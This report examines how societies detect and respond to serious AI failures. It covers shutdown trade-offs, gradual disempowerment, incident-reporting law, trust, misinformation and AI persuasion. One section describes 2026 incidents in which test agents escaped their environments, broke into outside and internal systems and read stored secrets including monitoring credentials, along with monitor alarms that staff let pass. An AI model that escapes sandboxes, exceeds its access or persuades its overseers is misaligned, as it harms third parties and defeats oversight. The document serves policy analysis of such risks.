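Airlines must carry two pilots on large passenger jets and test them regularly in simulators, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. This is expensive, and no such rule stopped the ambulance service in the example from cutting six jobs.

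### Would leaders order a shutdown in time?

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers the same hesitation at the scale of a country, when a loss of control is so serious that stopping it means switching off things people need. In a mild case, engineers disconnect one data centre. In a worse one, authorities shut down cloud regions and parts of the internet. In the worst, they cut the power, which could interrupt supplies of medicine, food and water for billions of people.

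He argues that a leader who expects a shutdown to starve people will delay it. If the country has stored food, secured its supply of medicines and built backup power, a shutdown does less harm, so the leader is more likely to order it while it can still help. This claim is unusual in disaster research, where coping capacity normally reduces the damage from a hazard without affecting the hazard itself. Here it would also help to stop the hazard.

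A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a leader wants to minimise expected deaths. An immediate shutdown is worth ordering when

p × e × L > C

where p is the chance that the AI system will cause a disaster if it keeps running, e is the share of the disaster that a shutdown would prevent, L is the number of deaths in the disaster and C is the number of deaths from the shutdown. Say the disaster would kill a million people and a shutdown would prevent all of it. On Monday the evidence puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent, and the figure doubles every day.

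| Country | Deaths from a shutdown | Chance of disaster that justifies it | Day the leader acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends little on AI | 10,000 | 1% | Monday |
| Depends heavily, unprepared | 200,000 | 20% | Saturday |
| Depends heavily, prepared | 50,000 | 5% | Thursday |

Preparation lets the country act two days sooner, but still three days later than if it had never become so dependent. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on three premises that Gruetzemacher argues for but does not test.

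One is that leaders weigh the harm a shutdown would do. This is plausible, but the prospect of serious harm does not always cause delay. In May 2021 the company Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on its computers, and within about an hour it shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The disruption did influence the chief executive's later decision to approve a ransom of $4.4 million, because he did not know how long the pipeline would otherwise be out of action. He also knew that criminals had attacked his company. The leader in the model, by contrast, has to act on Thursday, when the chance of disaster is only 8 percent. If she orders the shutdown, she will cause 50,000 deaths to prevent a disaster that probably would not have happened. Most politicians, prepared or not, would wait longer than the formula recommends.

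Gruetzemacher notes that lower costs do not make automatic circuit breakers more likely to act, because they trip at a preset level without an order. He recommends them for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. But whoever chooses the preset level faces the same trade-off in advance. The choice was easy for the futures exchange in the 2010 flash crash, where a five-second pause cost almost nothing, but it would be much harder for a power grid.

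The premise that preparation reduces the harm has the best support. Generators kept most hospitals working through the Iberian blackout, but in most places they had to run for less than a day, and a shutdown to contain an AI system might have to last for weeks. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no government has acted on their work. Stored food and generators also can't make up for a shortage of workers, such as when a city needs ten dispatchers and has four.

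The weakest premise is that a shutdown would work. Gruetzemacher accepts that his middle level of response assumes the authorities can reach and control the computers running the AI system. If these are in several countries, no government could do this alone, and he lists his paper's failure to discuss international cooperation among its main limits. He also doesn't cover how anyone would detect and confirm the problem. In the model, if a shutdown prevents only half of the disaster, the prepared country waits until Friday and the unprepared one until Sunday. If it prevents almost nothing, the leader should not order it at all, and preparation could do harm by making a useless shutdown look tolerable.

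### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose, without any emergency, the ability to switch off its AI systems. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this possibility in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes it as a process in which AI replaces workers and then economic decision-makers, fills culture with its own content, and runs a state that is efficient but gives citizens no say. No AI system has to seize power and, unlike in the accumulative route to collapse, nothing has to break.

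Kulveit argues in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that economies and states serve people mostly because they need people. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and citizens lose much of their power to object. Gruetzemacher counts the result as an accidental loss of control if people can no longer survive without AI or cannot agree to switch it off.

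*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to live. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that job losses need not lead to this, because the money that no longer goes to wages goes to the people who own the machines. They can use AI to invest it, and governments can tax it. He therefore expects power to end up with a few people rather than with nobody. If developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, he guesses that the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

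Kulveit thinks objections of this kind only move the problem from one part of society to another. If workers lose their bargaining power, people say that the state will redistribute the money. If the state loses its motive to do so, they say that democratic culture will hold it to its duty. If culture changes too, they turn back to the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of them assume that somebody still needs people. If nobody does, all three safeguards could fail together because they all depend on that need.

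Davidson doubts that the people at the very top would lose control, because the few dozen who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the leading countries could ask truthful AI advisers whether that was about to happen. Kulveit replies that the most capable AI systems will probably serve the companies and governments that built them, and that those institutions do not simply do what any one person wants. Formal power can outlast real power. British officials still collect tax in the king's name, but he does not decide how the government spends it. His predecessors resisted losing that power, though, and Charles I was beheaded in the struggle over it. Davidson's outcome seems more likely than Kulveit's because less has to go wrong, but it would leave most people no better able to switch off an AI system.

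Davidson also thinks society can deal with the problem as it appears, since it would develop slowly and visibly. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* cautions that "gradual" may mean only a few years. Waiting would give people time to understand the danger better, but acting on that knowledge would get harder each year if services keep shedding the staff who could run them by hand.

He adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That may well be true of some decisions, but it is still a reason to keep fallbacks in working order, because a society that can take back control of a decision has a way to find out whether it should have handed it over.

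Jedlička objects that every feedback loop in Kulveit's scenario, as in Kasirzadeh's, makes matters worse, whereas people can also resist a new technology and change its course. Leaving out resistance makes the decline look smoother than it would be. But Jedlička does not expect resistance to be peaceful, and thinks major social conflict could break out before very advanced AI exists, because people will act on what they expect it to do. Opponents would also have the most power early on. A strike by ten dispatchers stops an ambulance service that needs all ten, but once only four remain, a strike may achieve very little if the model can run without them.

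## Which weaknesses in institutions make the damage worse?

A fallback is useful only after somebody has noticed the failure, told the people who can act on it and persuaded them to act. In the earlier example of the faulty triage model, about five patients died each day, and the 200 hospitals took ten days to stop using it. Those ten days might break down like this:

| Step | What has to happen | Time | Weakness that would lengthen it |
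|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody compares deaths across hospitals and sees a pattern | 6 days | Nobody has the job of comparing records |
| Reporting | The supplier tells the other hospitals and the health ministry | 2 days | The supplier fears lawsuits, and no law makes it speak up |
| Decision | An official orders hospitals to stop using the model | 1 day | No official has the power, or nobody has agreed how much evidence is enough |
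| Response | Hospitals go back to the old version or to paper | 1 day | The plan is out of date, or staff don't believe the order |
| Relief | Injured patients get treatment and families get compensation | Months | Families must prove their case against a company with better lawyers |

Each day lost at any of the first four steps leads to 4.8 more deaths, so halving detection time, which saves three days, helps more than making the decision instantly, which saves only one. Delay does more harm when a failure spreads. If the number of new victims doubled every day, the eleventh day would do as much harm as the first ten combined. Relief affects how long survivors suffer, though it doesn't stop the failure.

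### The agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the tests. The damage was small compared with a disaster, but the incidents are evidence of how quickly institutions detect and report such failures. The dates come from the companies' accounts, OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and from two news reports, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

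| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they reached | Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and a few accounts on other services | Three organisations |
| First known sign | Late May: staff see agents using the internet without permission | April: the earliest intrusion, which nobody notices |
| Detection | 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff let the test continue. July: Hugging Face catches and stops the agents | 23 to 24 July: Anthropic checks its old test runs |
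| Who heard, and when | 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who is behind it. 21 July: OpenAI identifies itself | 27 July: Anthropic contacts the three organisations. 30 July: it tells the public |
| Official response | August: Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI. October: the European Commission asks for information | October: the Commission asks for information |

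OpenAI's alarm worked, but the people who received it let the test continue. The company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

Staff on call have good reason to doubt any single alarm that an AI model has broken into a real system, because such break-ins are very rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model, Claude, had done so, about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would also raise about 141 false alarms. A rule, fixed in advance, that pauses a test until somebody has checked the alarm is a better answer than blaming the staff. Each pause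 delays research by only a few hours, but an ambulance service could not as easily pause its dispatch model 141 times.

Anthropic's delay was almost entirely in detection. At least 85 days passed between the earliest intrusion and its discovery, and the company contacted the victims three days later. Anthropic found the intrusions because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search, which is probably the best argument for making companies report. If OpenAI had published what its staff saw in May, Anthropic might have started looking two months sooner.

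Hugging Face had security staff and its own AI agents watching for intruders, while the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. This is weak evidence about who was better defended, because the intrusion at Hugging Face was much larger, on 41 servers, and may have been easier to spot. Still, small organisations may have to rely on the company that caused the problem to tell them about it.

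Much of what the public knows comes from what the companies chose to publish. Both also asked METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to review what had happened. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, five weeks after it identified itself.

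### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. An incident is serious if it leads to:

- death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment
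- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that adds deadlines, including two days for disrupted infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

In the United States, the duty to report AI incidents comes from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The Future Society, a non-profit, also lists New York as requiring reports, but New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report.

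These deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so they don't shorten the time before anyone notices it. Even a 24-hour deadline would have saved Anthropic's victims only two days out of at least 88.

The laws also leave out most near misses. For example, the unauthorised internet use that OpenAI's staff saw in May had caused no known serious harm. California's law may not cover even the break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

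Hospitals and other customers get little from these rules, because the reports go to governments. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for suppliers of "high-risk" systems, including those used for emergency triage, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems by up to 16 months.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the 2026 incidents, because it exempts research. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned the companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the answers in early December and might open formal investigations that month or in January. According to people familiar with the matter, it could treat the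 incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. More than four months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents, it was still unclear whether the regulator with some of the strongest powers could use them.

The Commission is also looking into an earlier case, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions in May and took control of a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). A spokesman said on 7 September that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report.

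A stricter proposal would catch near misses. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would have developers write a "national security case" explaining why their system is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to tell the government. If OpenAI had claimed that its tests could not reach the internet, it would have had to report what staff saw in May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. The drawback is that officials could receive hundreds of trivial reports a week and end up like the engineer with 141 false alarms.

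### Who can order a response?

A report helps only if the person who receives it can act on it. The Future Society points out that the United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold. Gruetzemacher finds a large amount of work on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do after it happens.

A RAND study for the British government, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and companies do not agree on the warning signs of a loss of control. Developers' safety policies also set no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. OpenAI had a similar problem a year later, when its staff had the evidence but treated it as routine. Somani, Friedman and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains enough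 resources before anyone detects it. In that case, a slow decision does more than add a few days of harm, because the response may no longer work.

Britain had no law specifically about AI in January 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, which concluded that ministers lack the powers they would need in an AI crisis. TIME reported that the Centre wanted ministers to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to a model in an emergency. In February 2026 the Centre published a report on how the government could manage the risk of loss of control. The Centre also described a prototype "observatory" for detecting control incidents in the real world, which Longterm Wiki's *AI* lists among the Centre's projects. An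 outside observer of this kind might notice a failure before the developer does or is ready to admit it.

The government has accepted only part of this. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister confirmed that one department's register of AI risks includes loss of control. But the National Risk Register, which informs emergency planning, refers to AI only as a "chronic" risk. That label is meant for long-term challenges, so it is poorly suited to an AI failure that might unfold in days.

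In September 2026 the British government rejected a legal power to shut off dangerous AI. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports its argument that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. This is a good argument about a loss of control, since the system might be running on computers in another country, but a bad one about a faulty triage model, because British patients would be safe from it once British hospitals stopped using it, wherever it was running.

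A month later, on 19 October, the government took a different approach and proposed an amendment to its cyber security bill that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Such a power would help most with detection, but it would be harder to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Britain.

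The EU has gone further by letting the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. But this power applies to products on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes Chinese rules that require companies to register certain generative models and pass a security assessment before release. Registration helps in an emergency because officials know whom to call. The assessments cover a model's reliability but also whether it upholds "core socialist values", so a pass is limited evidence that anyone could contain the model.

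The United States has a national AI plan, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that it leaves open who has the authority to carry it out. Exercises might expose such gaps before an emergency does. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers during an AI crisis.

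Emergency powers can also make the damage worse. An official who can switch off a model can do it by mistake, or to silence critics who use it to publish. Time limits, quick court review and granting each power separately would reduce that risk. For example, a government can have the right to demand information within hours without the right to shut down a data centre.

### Trust and the response to Covid-19

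Legal powers are not much use if people ignore the orders issued under them. The best comparative evidence on this comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, and it applies to AI only by analogy. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021.

The researchers first estimated how many people in each country caught the virus, and what share of those infected died. They then adjusted for conditions that governments could not quickly change, including season, altitude, income and crowding for infections, and the age of the population for deaths. Finally, they tested whether the remaining differences were correlated with any of 28 other factors, such as hospital beds, corruption and trust. Testing 28 factors at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 1.4 false positives by chance,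 so they used a stricter threshold of 0.18 percent.

Scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful link with either infections or deaths among the infected, although other researchers have since disputed this. Neither health spending nor the number of hospital beds went with better results. Two measures of trust did go with fewer infections:

| | Share of the variation in infections it explains | Fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level |
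|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 7.4% | 12.9% (range 5.7 to 17.8) |
| Trust in other people | 16.5% | 40.3% (range 24.3 to 51.4) |

The last column is valid only if trust caused the difference, which the study can't show. Bollyky and colleagues tested the 28 factors one at a time. Countries where people trust one another also tend to have less corruption and less income inequality, so either of these could explain part of the difference. A government that handled the pandemic well might also have earned more trust before it was measured, since some of the trust surveys were as late as 2021. The infection figures are also estimates, and they range from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan.

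The main factors in the study left more than 60 percent of the variation in infections unexplained, so a country could have high trust and still do badly.

Later studies mostly support the link. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared deaths in mainly advanced countries and found that both kinds of trust went with fewer deaths. It found little sign that authoritarian governments did better than high-trust societies. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower death rates where social trust was higher. Its trust data come from surveys between 2002 and 2018, so a successful response to Covid-19 cannot have produced the trust. Inequality could still explain part of the result, as the study acknowledges.

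How much of this applies to AI depends on the kind of failure. A virus spreads through people, so their decisions to stay at home or get vaccinated affect how many others fall ill, but public trust does nothing to stop a faulty update spreading through software. Trust matters more when the response needs the public's cooperation. If a government shuts down a payment system to contain an AI agent, it needs people to believe its warnings and not to panic-buy. In the pandemic, trust in other people had the stronger link, and this makes sense for a shortage too, because shoppers who expect their neighbours to hoard have a reason to buy first.

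### Who is hit hardest?

There is little direct evidence about how the harm from a serious AI failure would divide between rich and poor, but savings would probably matter a lot. Suppose an AI model wrongly stops benefit payments to 10,000 households, and the agency takes ten days to correct the mistake. A fifth of the households have enough money for three days, and the rest have enough for 40. The 2,000 households with less money go without for a week. If the correction takes 20 days, they go without for 17, and the others still don't run out. A planner who looked only at the average household, which can last almost 33 days, would expect no hardship in either case.

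Slow institutions mostly hurt people who have no alternative. A wealthy patient can pay for a second opinion when the triage model is wrong, and a large company can hire lawyers when a fraud check freezes its account. Casey's results from the pandemic offer some support for this, since countries where wealth inequality was rising had higher death rates in 2020.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a closer analogy, although it used a crude calculation rather than AI. Between 2015 and 2019 the government spread people's yearly income evenly across the year to check whether they had been overpaid benefits. The method gave wrong answers for anyone with irregular work. Officials unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, who often had to find years-old payslips to prove they owed nothing.

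Members of a tribunal ruled against the method in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind, and the government went on using the method until late 2019. The problem had been detected in individual cases, but institutions failed to report it properly and act on it. The delay harmed poor people because the scheme targeted people who had claimed benefits.

Countries, like households, differ in how vulnerable they are. A state that runs its hospitals on a foreign company's model may have no engineers who can examine the model and no alternative supplier. The EU can put pressure on a supplier by threatening a fine or a ban, but a country that accounts for a thousandth of the supplier's sales has little leverage. Chatham House (2026) finds that even middle powers are struggling to close a widening gap in AI capacity with the United States and China.

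One remedy is to rely less on foreign technology. Mark Boost, the head of a British cloud company, told ITPro that emergency powers to switch off AI solve only half of the national security problem, because Britain depends so heavily on suppliers abroad. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right that powers over British data centres can't repair a service that runs elsewhere. However, building a domestic alternative is expensive, and a small country's own supplier might be less reliable than the foreign one it replaced.

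The information gap may be the hardest for poorer states to close. The Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, whether their agents had reached any organisation in the EU, even though it has an AI Office, legal powers and a market that both companies want. A country with none of these might never find out that a foreign AI system had broken into one of its hospitals.

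## How does the information people receive affect the harm?

Institutions can deal with an AI failure only if they have the right information, and the people in danger need it too. Suppose an AI system that runs a city's waterworks starts adding too little chlorine. Four things then have to happen:

| What has to happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The sensors report only to the faulty AI system, which shows normal readings |
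| Agree on what happened | Doctors blame the water, while the water company blames a stomach virus |
| Warn people | Phone networks jam because everyone calls at once |
| Be believed | A fake warning went round last month, and people take this one for another |

If each of the four steps works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four work together only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The overall success rate also can't be higher than that of the weakest step. If people believe only half of the warnings they get, for example, better sensors can't raise the success rate above 50 percent.

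In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes that supply it with reliable information. They worked through invented crises in workshops. The pressures they describe include publishers who sacrifice truth for attention, close-knit groups that reject unwelcome information, and technology that makes it harder to judge a source. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes how false claims about cures and face coverings made it harder to coordinate the public response to the pandemic.

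Hypothetical crises can show how a response might break down, but not how often that happens. The term "epistemic security" is also so broad that it covers both a jammed phone network and a conspiracy theory, though engineers can fix only the first.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii, 13 January 2018

On the morning of Saturday, January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. AI played no part, so the case is only an analogy, but investigators timed the events to the minute. Most of the times in the table come from *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The 8:19 entry draws on the Congressional Research Service (2018) and the state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018).

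| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A supervisor starts a surprise drill with a recording that begins and ends with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also includes "this is not a drill" |
| 8:07 | A warning officer sends a real alert to phones, televisions and radios |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert, and the staff realise what has happened |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
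| 8:12 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops further copies but does not tell anyone it was wrong |
| 8:19 | Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, tweets that it is a false alarm, and a local news app tells its users |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | The governor shares it, having not known his Twitter password |
| 8:30 | The agency phones FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and they agree within 45 seconds on the type of message to send |
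| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, televisions and radios |

The agency knew about its mistake within two minutes but took another 36 to correct it through the channels that had spread it. Oliveira partly blames a mistaken belief that the agency had to consult FEMA first. But the call to FEMA was short. Much more time passed before staff met at 8:27 to choose a message, and again between 8:31, when they began to prepare it, and 8:45, when it went out. Staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but it had no step for a false alert. Another branch of the agency had already pointed out that it needed one.

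People in the same room also understood the situation differently. The officer who sent the alert reported hearing "this is not a drill" and believing it, while colleagues heard the word "exercise" and knew it was a drill. No second person had to approve the alert. The software showed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", but it showed the same prompt before a test.

Once the false missile alert was sent in Hawaii, an effective warning system made the harm worse by spreading the error quickly. According to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), most broadcasters and all four national phone companies passed the alert on within seconds, and the system gave them no way to question it.

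McGinnis, an FCC official, told the Senate that Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 caused "widespread panic". University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey in which most respondents looked for news and checked what other people were doing, which disaster researchers call milling, rather than taking shelter at once. The survey, reported by DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, recruited volunteers through social media and email, so it may have missed people who ran for cover. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, also found people asking on Twitter whether the threat was real. After the correction, some asked how they could trust the next alert.

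DeYoung interprets earlier research as showing that false alarms generally don't make people ignore later warnings, although her respondents said they would trust a tsunami warning more than another missile warning. University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* reports that many people stayed anxious for days afterward.

Milling, or seeking confirmation before acting on an alarm, is sensible when the alarm is false and dangerous when it is real, and it works only if people can reach a second source. During Hawaii's false missile alert, many calls to 911 did not connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). Calls from the public also overwhelmed the state emergency management agency's lines, and none of its staff reported using the priority phone service they had for such occasions.

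A warning channel can also fail without any false message. The State of Hawaii's *Joint Committee Meeting August 14 2025 Minutes* (2025) records an outage at the phone company Verizon that began when vandals cut a cable in California. The first backup route could still carry calls, but a faulty card stopped the signals that set them up. The second backup lacked the capacity for all the ordinary and 911 calls that moved to it. Hawaii's mobile networks rely on mainland equipment to connect calls, so the damage in California disrupted emergency calls in Hawaii.

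### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes do harm when people believe them, but they also make real evidence easier to dismiss. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this second effect the "liar's dividend" in 2018, because it benefits anyone who wants to deny the truth.

A careful person can make this mistake without being gullible or biased. Suppose someone sees a video of a fire at a chemical plant and would otherwise have thought there was a 10 percent chance of such a fire. If there is a fire, the chance that a video appears is 90 percent. If there isn't, a fake might appear anyway. The chance that the fire is real is then:

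Fakes are rare (1 percent): 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 91 percent

Fakes are common (30 percent): 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 percent

The video is genuine in both cases, but in the second case a reasonable viewer would probably ignore it. Another video, filmed independently, would raise the chance to 50 percent, and a third would raise it to 75 percent. Copies of the first video would not raise it, however many people shared them.

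In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain support by calling true stories about their scandals fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Calling the story fake raised support for the politician among voters of different parties. According to Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, it worked better than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video, and it did not reduce trust in the media generally.

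The result for video may not last, because the paper appeared in early 2024, before convincing AI video was cheap and easy to make. Viewers now have better reasons to doubt what they see. The finding on media trust is reassuring, but a survey experiment can't measure how years of false denials would affect that trust.

A company whose triage model had failed could use the same tactic against nurses' written complaints, and it would need to create doubt only briefly. In the earlier triage example, a denial that delayed the response by two days would lead to about ten more deaths.

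### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100 towards the position the model argued for. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

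Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive combinations of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of the claims they produced were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent. The false claims may have been a by-product, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

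Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI beat them by 4.6 points. After more coaching, the debaters matched an AI that had to write at their pace, about 50 words every 90 seconds. Without that limit, the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from speed and volume. This would matter in an emergency, when officials may have only a few people to answer thousands of questions.

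AI can spread false beliefs about as well as it corrects them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of the model had similar effects.

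More encouragingly, a follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the fall in belief stayed at about 11 points. This helps if the developer controls the instructions, but a criminal would leave this one out.

In an emergency, people's actions matter more than their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They found that a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already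 supported the cause. Studies of opinion may therefore be a poor guide to whether people would obey an evacuation order. The petition results may be a poor guide too, because signing a petition is much easier than leaving home.

### How accurate are AI assistants about the news?

Most people who ask an AI assistant about a crisis want facts, and the assistant can mislead them even if nobody has told it to. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), is one of the largest tests of this. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. According to the companion BBC/EBU toolkit, they evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

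According to the German broadcaster DW, which took part, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31 percent had serious problems with sources, and 20 percent had major factual errors. The rate of problems varied a lot between assistants. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports 76 percent for Gemini, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The 20 percent figure matters most to somebody deciding whether to drink the tap water. A missing source does no direct harm, though it makes a wrong answer harder to catch. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have a reason to judge the assistants harshly. The companies have replaced the models since then, so the percentages are probably out of date.

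Outdated answers from AI assistants are likely to remain a problem in emergencies. *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, published by The News International, gives the example of ChatGPT naming Francis as the current pope months after his death. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date and has to search for anything newer. In the first hour of a crisis, a search may find only rumours and outdated reassurances. A good assistant would then say that nobody knows yet, but the toolkit lists an over-confident tone among the faults the journalists found.

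### When the failed system is the one people consult

An outage is the easiest failure to recognise because the assistant stops answering. Its users then turn to phones and websites, perhaps all at once, and these can become overloaded, as Hawaii's phone lines did.

An assistant with a shared error keeps answering, so a worried patient who asks the same question again gets the same mistake. Asking the model whether it is working properly doesn't help, because it may have no information about its own fault.

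If people misuse an AI system or lose control of it, its answers could be deliberately misleading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention the concern that an AI system with the wrong goals could try to persuade the people responsible for checking it. Their experiments did not test this, but the results give reason to doubt that an expert would always win the argument.

A natural precaution is to ask a second assistant, but different models often make the same mistakes. They can also find the same false news report, in which case all of them may be wrong even if none has a fault. Suppose three assistants each give the wrong answer 20 percent of the time to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the tap water is safe:

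| | Independent errors | Half of each assistant's errors come from a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| The answer is wrong, given that all three agree | 1.5% | 13.8% |

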